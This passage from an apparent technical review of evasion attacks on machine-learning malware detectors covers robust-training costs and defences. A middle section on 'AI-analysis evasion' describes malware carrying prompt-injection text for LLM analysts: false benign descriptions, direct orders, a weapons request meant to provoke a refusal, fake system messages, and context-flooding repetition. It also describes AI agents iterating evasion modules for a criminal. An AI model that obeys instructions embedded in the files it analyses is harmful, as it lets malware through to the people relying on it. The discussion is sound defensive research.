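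The researchers' own method trains a separate model for each product to predict which bytes matter in a new file. It then encrypts those bytes, and the altered program restores them when it runs. On average, 83.78% of the altered files evaded the product, and the rate for Windows Defender was 82.15%. When the researchers checked 48 programs, 44 still worked after the encryption. If that share held for all the files, about 77% would both evade detection and work. GAMMA and MalGuise had to rely on outputs from the researchers' substitute models, so they might have done better with direct access to the products.

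Collecting the training data was the most demanding part of the study. Each malicious file took an average of 67 queries and 1.91 seconds. At that rate, the roughly 120,000 malicious files in the dataset would take about 64 hours per product. The researchers could easily make this many queries because the products ran on their own computers, with no limit on the number of scans. One high-end consumer graphics card was then enough to train the models. An attacker who wanted to disguise only one file wouldn't need the models, since probing that file directly would take far fewer queries.

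The method also kept working for longer than Skylight Cyber's. Seven months later, the researchers rescanned the altered files with newer versions of seven of the products, and the average evasion rate had fallen by only about 7 percentage points. But the researchers had kept their files private, so the vendors had no samples to study, as they would if an attacker used the method widely.

It is debatable whether these files count as adversarial examples. When the deciding bytes belong to a hand-written signature, no learned model has made a mistake. The disguise is ordinary encryption, and the attacker uses the researchers' models only to find where to apply it. Yang and colleagues tested only static scanning. The program has to decrypt the hidden bytes before using them, and a product that inspects memory or watches the program's behaviour could still catch it then.

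## What malware authors have been seen to do against AI analysis

Security companies increasingly use large language models to help examine suspicious files, and some malware authors now put text in their files for those models to read. This practice is called AI-analysis evasion. A comment addressed to an AI leaves little doubt about its target, and researchers usually lack such clear evidence of an attacker's intent. Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell how phishers had chosen the changes to their pages.

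### How text in a file reaches the model

Analysis software first extracts readable material from a file, such as comments and messages, or converts machine code back into something like source code. It then sends this material to the model with a question, such as whether the file is malicious or what one of its functions does. The answer may become a verdict or help a person decide what to look at next.

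The model receives the question and the file's contents together. Developers can mark where the file begins and ends, but according to ESET's *GuardBreaker*, today's models have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The model may therefore follow a sentence in the file that looks like an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and hidden instructions to AI reviewers also rely on it.

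Text in a file can also mislead older detectors, but only by changing the score they give the file. Text from an online game did this to Cylance's model, whose task had been fixed by training. A language model takes its task from text, so an attacker can try to change the task by adding text to the file.

The added text doesn't interfere with the malware, because a computer skips comments when it runs a script, and a compiled program can carry a message it never uses. Attackers therefore avoid the problem that broke many of the altered Android apps.

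### What attackers write

The known examples use several kinds of text.

| What the text contains | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A false description of the file | The model reports a harmless program | FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an intruder remote control of a computer |
| A direct order | The model drops its task and reports no malware | Skynet, a prototype from 2025 |
| A request for dangerous help | The model refuses to continue | GuardBreaker, found in a script used against a target in Ukraine |
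| Fake error messages | The model stops early or gives up | Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers |
| A phrase repeated tens of thousands of times | The model runs out of room before it reaches the malicious code | A package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code |

Early attempts were poor. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a malware sample that someone uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in June 2025. When Check Point tested the file on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the instruction in it and continued their analysis. The program was unfinished and only printed the data it was supposed to steal. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that it was clearly not the work of a state-level group.

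A year later, state-aligned groups were using the idea. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links the Gaslight backdoor, with high confidence, to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages reporting problems such as expired credentials, a full disk and repeated failures. The messages imitate the formatting that analysis software uses to separate its own instructions from a file's contents, so a model may mistake them for messages from that software and abandon the analysis.

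No static engine on VirusTotal flagged Gaslight in late June, a month after someone uploaded it. The fake messages were aimed at language models, not conventional engines, so this doesn't show that they worked. SentinelLABS reports no test of the messages on a model.

### How often the text works

The broadest study comes from Cisco's security research group, Talos. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced attempts to evade AI analysis across 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In the earliest family, FRUITSHELL, the script opens with a two-line comment addressed to AI models. The comment describes the script as performing a harmless mathematical task, but the script contains no code for that task.

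Over the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people had copied the comment without the program. They could do this easily because FRUITSHELL is publicly available (Assured, 2025). The nine scripts ranged from simple to advanced.

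In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a high rate for techniques that take almost no effort, but it describes only the AI part of a defence. If the other checks miss one malicious file in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, only 3.5% of malicious files would get past both.

A defender could also run the model three times and investigate a file if any of the runs called it malicious. If the runs were independent, the text would work all three times in only about 4% of cases:

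$$0.35^3 \approx 0.043$$

The real benefit would probably be smaller, since text that misleads a model once is more likely to mislead it again.

### Why Talos considers the text detectable

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect the text by searching for it, because it has to be plain text for the model to read it. Malware authors usually encrypt the revealing parts of a program, but the model couldn't read an encrypted message. Even if the analysis software decodes hidden text before passing it to the model, a defender can search the decoded version.

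*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a set of tools that Talos uses, including a filter that looks for text addressed to AI systems. The filter searches information that other services have already extracted from files, so nobody has to download or run the malware.

But a filter built on known phrases will catch every exact copy of FRUITSHELL's comment and may still miss the same claim in new words. The 84 samples are best read as a minimum. A broader search would find more but might also flag harmless files, such as those with notes for AI coding assistants. Still, a message to an AI can itself be a sign of malware, since the developer of an ordinary program has little reason to deny that it is malicious.

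The argument also doesn't cover malware that disguises its code from AI systems but contains no message to them that a defender could look for. Intezer's *Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble BabbleLoader* describes a loader built to evade both traditional and AI-based detection. In a one-week project in April 2026, Elastic researchers used AI to write disguises that worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

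### An attempt to make the model refuse

The GuardBreaker comment is a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET found it in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack in Ukraine. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a program that delivers further malware. According to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), UAC-0099 has previously handed targets to Sandworm, which is linked to Russian military intelligence.

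Developers train language models to decline requests for help with weapons, so a model that mistakes the comment for such a request may stop before it reaches the malicious code. The malware then gets through if the software around the model treats a missing answer as a clean result. If the software instead passes the file to a person, the comment has drawn attention to a script that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

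BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) noted in early September that public reports had not identified any model or security product that the comment had bypassed. The case is good evidence of what the group was trying to do, but it doesn't show that the group succeeded.

Someone tried this before UAC-0099. In June, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quoted an analysis of spyware that opened with fake system instructions and other text meant to trigger a refusal. According to the analysis, byte patterns and behaviour checks still work because they don't rely on a language model. The trick mainly threatens systems that use a model first and don't isolate the file's contents.

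Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that defenders need to be able to customise the restrictions on their models. This could reduce refusals, but it wouldn't help against a false description like FRUITSHELL's, which contains nothing that would trigger a refusal.

### Whether these files are adversarial examples

FRUITSHELL is an adversarial example in the broad sense, because its comment is meant to make a model classify a malicious script as harmless. Skynet is one too, even though its attack failed, because an adversarial example doesn't have to succeed.

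GuardBreaker is less straightforward, because a model that declines to help with a nuclear weapon is doing what its developers intended. It still makes a mistake by treating the comment as a request, since the correct answer to the question it was asked is that the script is malicious. The npm package that repeats a phrase is a harder case. If the repeated text fills the model's context window, the model may never process the malicious code, and the failure is then more in the whole system than in the model's judgement. Hiding code beyond the part of a file that the original MalConv reads is similar.

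A two-line comment is a small change to a script, but it meets the narrow definition only if the same model judges the script correctly without the comment and wrongly with it. Nobody has published such a comparison for GuardBreaker. Anyone who opens the file can also see the comment, unlike the invisible changes to images that made the narrow definition familiar.

### What the text shows about motive

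Malware authors, including groups aligned with Russia and North Korea, will target a model when a few lines of text might be enough to mislead it. This supports the view that machine-learning detectors have real adversaries. It also supports the argument that attackers choose easy methods, since anyone can copy a comment into a file without knowing which product will scan it.

Because the text is so cheap, its presence is weak evidence that attackers expect it to work well. Suppose a successful infection is worth $1,000, an AI analyst would otherwise stop one file in 100, and the text defeats that analyst one time in ten. The text is then worth an average of $1 per file:

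$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 1$$

The possible benefit outweighs the effort of pasting in a comment, though the attacker also risks a defender searching for it. Some authors may not have weighed these things at all. Check Point could only speculate about why Skynet's author included the instruction, and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

There are also signs of commercial demand. Darktrace lists "AI evasion" among the features of Xillen Stealer, a program for stealing passwords and other data that its sellers market on Telegram. The list doesn't show that the feature works or involves text, but the sellers presumably think it will attract buyers.

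### Malware that calls an AI model

Attackers can also use AI, which might make any detector easier to evade. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. Geller's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) reports at least five such malware families.

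Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental. It used Google's Gemini model to try to rewrite its own code to evade detection. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using PROMPTSTEAL in live operations.

Malware that successfully rewrote itself could evade signatures, because each copy would contain different bytes. But malware that calls a model to do the rewriting needs a prompt, the address of an AI service and often an access key. Fetterman's tools search for these traces, so using a model to evade signatures can give defenders another way to detect the malware.

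### How much of it reaches victims

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is much less alarming. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on customers' computers. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached.

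Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think its developers wrote partly with AI. The developers built all seven within six days, a pace that Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. Unit 42's products classified every version as malware, and it concludes that AI changes how people write malicious code but doesn't help the code evade detection.

The 3% figure has several limits. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before Google's report and well before GuardBreaker. The figure also counts samples rather than victims, and one of the 12 samples, a fake recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations. Most importantly, Unit 42 looked for exact copies of known files, so it would have missed malware that differs for every victim. Producing such variants is one of the main things AI could make easier.

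Other companies' figures are mixed. Arctic Wolf found that signature-based antivirus software missed 39% of its AI-assisted malware samples at the time of collection. That rate is hard to interpret without the same figure for new malware written by people. Only 1.4% of the samples had links to known attackers, targeted attacks or criminal groups.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed a year of casework up to June 2026 and found 38 genuine cases involving AI. In 35 of them, attackers abused AI products or brands, mostly with fake installers. Sophos had not confirmed any case in its own records of malware that called a model while running. However, finished code often doesn't show whether AI wrote it, so this count may miss many attackers who used AI during development.

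### A criminal testing lab

The best evidence that AI has made evasion easier comes from one of the three remaining Sophos cases. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who used Cursor, a commercial programming tool, and AI agents to develop malware. The agents read published security research, picked out techniques and tried them against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft on separate virtual machines. They produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques.

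This attacker built and tested in a cycle much like Outflank's, but used agents based on an existing commercial model, so the model needed no special training. A person still reviewed the results and directed the work. The purpose was clearly criminal, as Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that the same operator later used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data.

The agents reported that the modules often failed at first and almost always succeeded after several rounds, but Sophos says the lab's own records don't necessarily support that claim. Sophos found the operation when one of the attacker's test machines showed up in a customer's account and set off alerts. Attackers who test against a real product therefore risk being discovered, a risk that attackers in a research contest don't face.

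Google Threat Intelligence Group has since reported wider use of AI in malware development. Its February 2026 update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes productivity gains in late 2025. In a later report, the group says AI has also sped up work on malware that changes its form and on decoy code meant to mislead analysts.

With these gains, it takes less work to develop a method and produce each candidate, but the share of candidates that succeed doesn't necessarily rise. FunkSec's developers could produce a new version almost daily, yet none of the seven got past Unit 42's products. Producing candidates more easily helps an attacker only if some get through and the attacker can find out which ones.

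Cisco Talos studied logs of attackers' conversations with AI models and found that novices mostly assembled buggy malware, while sophisticated attackers got more out of similar tools. So far, AI seems to have made evasion easier, but most of all for attackers who were already capable of it.

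## Whether robust models repay their cost

If AI makes evasion easier, the owner of a detector has more reason to make the model itself robust, meaning that attackers can't reliably fool it. But a robust model takes much more computing to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is worth having only if it prevents enough damage to make up for both.

### The break-even point

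Raff and colleagues, who argue that most companies don't need robust models, compare the two options with a short calculation. The ordinary model gets a share A of ordinary inputs right and the robust one gets A − z right, so z is the accuracy that the owner gives up. Attacks make up a share p of all inputs. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while attacks fool the robust model only as often as ordinary inputs do. The expected costs are then equal when

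$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=(1-A+z)\,\bigl[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\bigr]$$

with the ordinary model on the left and the robust one on the right. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that the owner should accept:

$$z=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

(The paper's simplified equation omits a factor of z, but its worked example gives the same result.) If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula reduces to z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and is attacked on one input in 100, z is 0.0095, so a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate.

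If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, z rises to about 0.48. A robust model would then break even at only 47% accuracy, though nobody would keep a detector that was wrong on most inputs. The figure mainly shows how much the break-even point depends on cₐ, which companies can seldom estimate well.

The share of attacks is also hard to estimate. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand. If a sample of 300 contains no attacks, the share is probably below 1%. For malware, this works only if the people checking can recognise a file built to look harmless.

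The calculation favours robust models because real attacks sometimes fail against ordinary models and often succeed against robust ones. But it may also undervalue robust models by treating p as fixed. Attackers choose their methods partly by what works, so they may attack a weak model more often than a robust one.

Robust models also cost more to train. By Raff and colleagues' figures, training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000, and a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. If every error costs c, the robust model saves c(pA − z) per input. Suppose it loses half a percentage point of accuracy in the example above, each error costs $1, and robust training costs an extra $100,000. The saving is $0.0045 per input, so the owner recovers the extra training cost after about 22 million inputs. A large email service would scan that many files quickly, but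 a small company might have to retrain the model long before then.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed attack as one error each, so it is a poor measure for malware detection, where clean files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service scans a million files, 100 of them adversarial examples. A robust model stops 90 that the ordinary model would have missed, but raises the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, or 11 for each attack it stops. Many companies would accept this, since cleaning up an infection can cost far more than investigating 11 false alarms. If the rate rose by one percentage point instead, the model would add about 111 false alarms for each attack it stopped, and users might start to ignore the warnings.

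Researchers therefore often fix the false-alarm rate, typically at 0.1%, and compare how much malware each detector catches. Measured this way, the drawback of robustness is the additional ordinary malware that the robust model misses.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, and most of the computing time goes to producing the adversarial examples. A gradient attack takes about 0.002 seconds to alter the list of numbers that represents a Windows program, but the altered list may not correspond to any program. An attack that edits the program itself and checks that it still works takes about 45 seconds.

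In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which are easier to generate, protects models well enough against realistic attacks. They trained models on either unrealistic or realistic attacks, then ran the realistic attacks against both. The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model classified correctly.

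| Task | Realistic attack | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

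For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which swaps characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". Training on it helped a little, but less than training on TextFooler, even when it ran four times as long.

The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable here. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Yet people who send abuse do misspell words to get past filters, and few would search for synonyms. An abuse filter might gain more from training on the "unrealistic" examples, though this experiment didn't test that.

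The film-review result also suggests that adversarial training is rarely worthwhile for a sentiment classifier. Training on TextFooler examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 83.7% to 80.5% and raised it on attacked reviews by 12.2 percentage points. If all errors are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 21% of reviews.

The detectors in this test looked for network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one person's control. The unrealistic attack changed traffic measurements without regard to the links between them, such as the link between packet and byte counts. None of its examples could have been real traffic, but training on them stopped every FENCE attack, on Neris and on two other datasets. Both attacks exploited the same weakness, making their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port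 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. On one of the other datasets, the detector was only slightly better than guessing to begin with, so its perfect score there means little.

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples did almost nothing to protect the malware detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried three attacks that take little computation, and training on the best of them raised the detector's accuracy on AIMED's files by 0.6 points. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference. One of the three attacks obeyed every known rule about how a file's features relate to one another, but it didn't help either. AIMED's changes were far larger and went in other directions. For instance, it altered many of the features that record which Windows functions a program imports. Defenders therefore need training examples that resemble what attackers do, not just examples with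 plausible feature values.

### Adversarial training for raw-byte detectors

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues adversarially trained the classifier MalConv using three attacks designed to keep a program working. The first replaces instructions with equivalent ones, the second moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and the third appends bytes to the file. With the earlier software, producing enough examples of the first attack would have taken about 31 years. The researchers sped up the code, stopped each attack early and spread the work over 13 servers, which cut a training run to between one and ten days.

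They then attacked the trained models with full knowledge of their parameters, using 100 malicious files. The table gives the attackers' success rates.

| Attack | Original model | Best model trained on this attack alone | Model trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| Replacing instructions | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Appending bytes | 84% | 30% | 21% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the original model caught 96.1% of ordinary malware and the model trained on all three attacks caught 91.2%. From these figures one can work out how common an attack must be before the robust model misses fewer files overall. Let q be the share of malicious files that use the code-moving attack. The robust model loses 4.9 points on the rest and gains 76 points on these, so it breaks even when

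$$4.9\,(1-q)=76\,q$$

which gives a q of about 6%. For the appending attack, the answer is about 7%. For the instruction-replacing attack, which seldom fooled the original model, it is about 27%. If attackers rarely use these methods, as the view that they have cheaper means suggests, the original model catches more malware.

The results also show that the training examples have to be good attacks. Training on examples made by moving code at random, without using the gradient to choose the changes, lowered the code-moving attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%. But stronger examples can do harm. When the researchers included attacks that appended more data, the detector caught only 17% of ordinary malware at the same false-alarm rate.

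Some of the protection carried over to methods not used in training. The model trained on all three attacks correctly classified 49% of files altered by a mixture of other changes, such as renaming sections of the file, compared with 23% for the original model.

Some of the same researchers later found a method that needs much less computing. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues estimate that the best all-round model from the earlier work would take 174 days of processor time to train. Their new method overwrites the most influential bytes in each file, without requiring that the file still run. A first version of this idea cut detection of ordinary malware to 86%. The new version imitates real attacks more closely and discourages the model from relying on a few bytes. It reduced the strongest attack's success rate from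 as much as 100% to below 20% and used 91% less computing on average, while the model still caught over 95% of ordinary malware. That loss of ordinary detection is so small that even rare attacks could justify it.

This result differs from the malware result of Dyrmishi and colleagues, even though both studies trained on unrealistic examples. The files here were broken in ways that resembled the attacks, whereas the unrealistic examples in the other study had little in common with AIMED's. Training files apparently don't have to run, as long as they push the model in the direction that attackers would.

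### What a guarantee covers

These figures come from particular attacks, and a better attack could do more damage. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the model's answer.

One design cuts a file into pieces, lets a classifier judge each piece separately and takes a majority vote. If an attacker overwrites bytes in k pieces, at most k votes can change. With m votes for "malicious" and b for "benign", the verdict is certain to stand as long as

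$$m-b>2k$$

Suppose 70 of 100 pieces look malicious. If an attacker rewrites any 19 pieces, at least 51 will still look malicious, so the result can't change. This holds against any future attack algorithm, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the bytes.

However, the guarantee covers only a limited number of overwritten bytes. Inserting bytes near the start of the file shifts everything after them across the boundaries between pieces, so every vote could change, and packing the program rewrites nearly all of it. Malware authors can do both, so the guarantee has the same weakness as the standard rules for images. The guarantee also doesn't cover malware that the detector misses before anyone alters it, and a classifier that processes only one small piece at a time may miss more such malware.

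### Retraining against a learned attacker

The choice of training attack also matters for Android detectors. To strengthen seven detectors, McFadden and colleagues used REPLICANT, their program that learns a strategy for adding benign code to malware. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker with full knowledge of the current detector, collected the altered apps that got past it, and retrained the detector with those apps included. They did the same with the transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, then tested each set of detectors against both attacks.

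| Training | REPLICANT's success rate | Transplant attack's success rate | Score on ordinary apps in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 80.4 |
| On REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |
| On the transplant attack | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |

The score, out of 100, reflects both missed malware and false alarms. The transplant attack always picks the most useful pieces of code first, so its examples are repetitive. Detectors that learn to resist them remain vulnerable to other combinations. REPLICANT tries many combinations while learning, which gives the detector more varied examples.

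The drop in performance on ordinary apps differed widely between detectors. One built from decision trees lost 1.5 points, and the two attacks then succeeded on less than 4% of malware. A linear detector already hardened against evasion lost almost 18 points. An average over seven detectors is therefore a poor guide to how much any one of them would lose.

The robustness also depended on what code the attacker could add. In another test, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against an attacker with half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of the malware when limited to the same half, but on 91.3% when it could use all the pieces. A real attacker can take code from any benign app, so this is probably the study's most important result for anyone considering such training.

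Detectors also need regular updates because software changes. When the researchers updated the strengthened detectors each month with new apps but no new adversarial examples, the detectors lost some robustness, and attacks succeeded on about 20% of malware over three years. Adding new adversarial examples each month kept the success rate below 1% with almost no loss in ordinary performance. But the attackers in this test used only the strategy they had learned at the start while the detectors kept improving, and real attackers would adapt too. Like the study's attack results, these figures come from calculations with features.

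### The defence in Gmail

The attack on Magika, Gmail's file-type model, worked because Google had published the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues looked for a private version that attacks developed on the public one wouldn't fool. They wanted only to ensure that the model was no longer the weakest part of the system, not to make it immune to adversarial examples.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. The undefended model identified 99% of ordinary files correctly. Training it to withstand changes to 10 bytes lowered this to 97%, and training for 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the model was trained to withstand. Having the model read slightly different parts of each file reduced accuracy very little, but an attacker who trained enough substitute models could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

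The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes before the model processes them. It uses AES, a standard encryption method that substitutes and mixes bytes over several rounds using a secret key. Gmail applies only one round, to blocks of 16 bytes, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. Identical blocks always produce identical results, so the patterns that distinguish file types survive in a new form. More rounds would hide those patterns, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added them. One round had little effect on accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file.

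An attacker without the key can still train substitute models, but each one learns from bytes scrambled differently. A change that would fool a substitute becomes a different change once Gmail scrambles it, and usually has no useful effect. When Nasr and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 512 substitutes with different keys, changing 50 bytes fooled the protected model only 20% of the time.

That figure is for attacks limited to 50 changed bytes, but in most common formats an attacker can alter more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file. The protected model made more mistakes as the number of changed bytes grew, even when the changes were random. An attacker who can test files against the real system also does better than one who relies on substitutes, and anyone who obtained the key could attack the model directly. Nasr and colleagues claim only that having the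 public model no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

They also suspect that the method works because file types look so different. Telling malware from clean programs depends on subtler patterns, which even one round of scrambling might destroy.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A fully robust model is one that no permitted change can fool. After more than a decade of research, nobody has achieved this for a detector that people would want to use. Nasr and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks more expensive instead, which fits the economic view of attackers. If attackers' success rate falls from 90% to 20%, they need an average of five attempts for each success instead of about 1.1. The extra attempts hardly matter when each is nearly free, but they matter a good deal when each uses up an email account or gives the defender another sample to study.

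The weaker aim suits systems with several layers, where one model's mistake isn't a disaster. It is not enough for a system whose safety depends on the model never making an obvious mistake, because even a difficult attack has to work only once. Attacks can also become easier again once someone publishes or sells a method, although the owner of a keyed model could then choose a new key and retrain.

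Keeping a key secret is practical for Google because the model runs on its own servers. An antivirus company that installs its detector on customers' computers would have to include the key, which a determined attacker could extract. Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for such products. Their makers would have to rely more on adversarial training and keep repeating it as attackers find new material to add.
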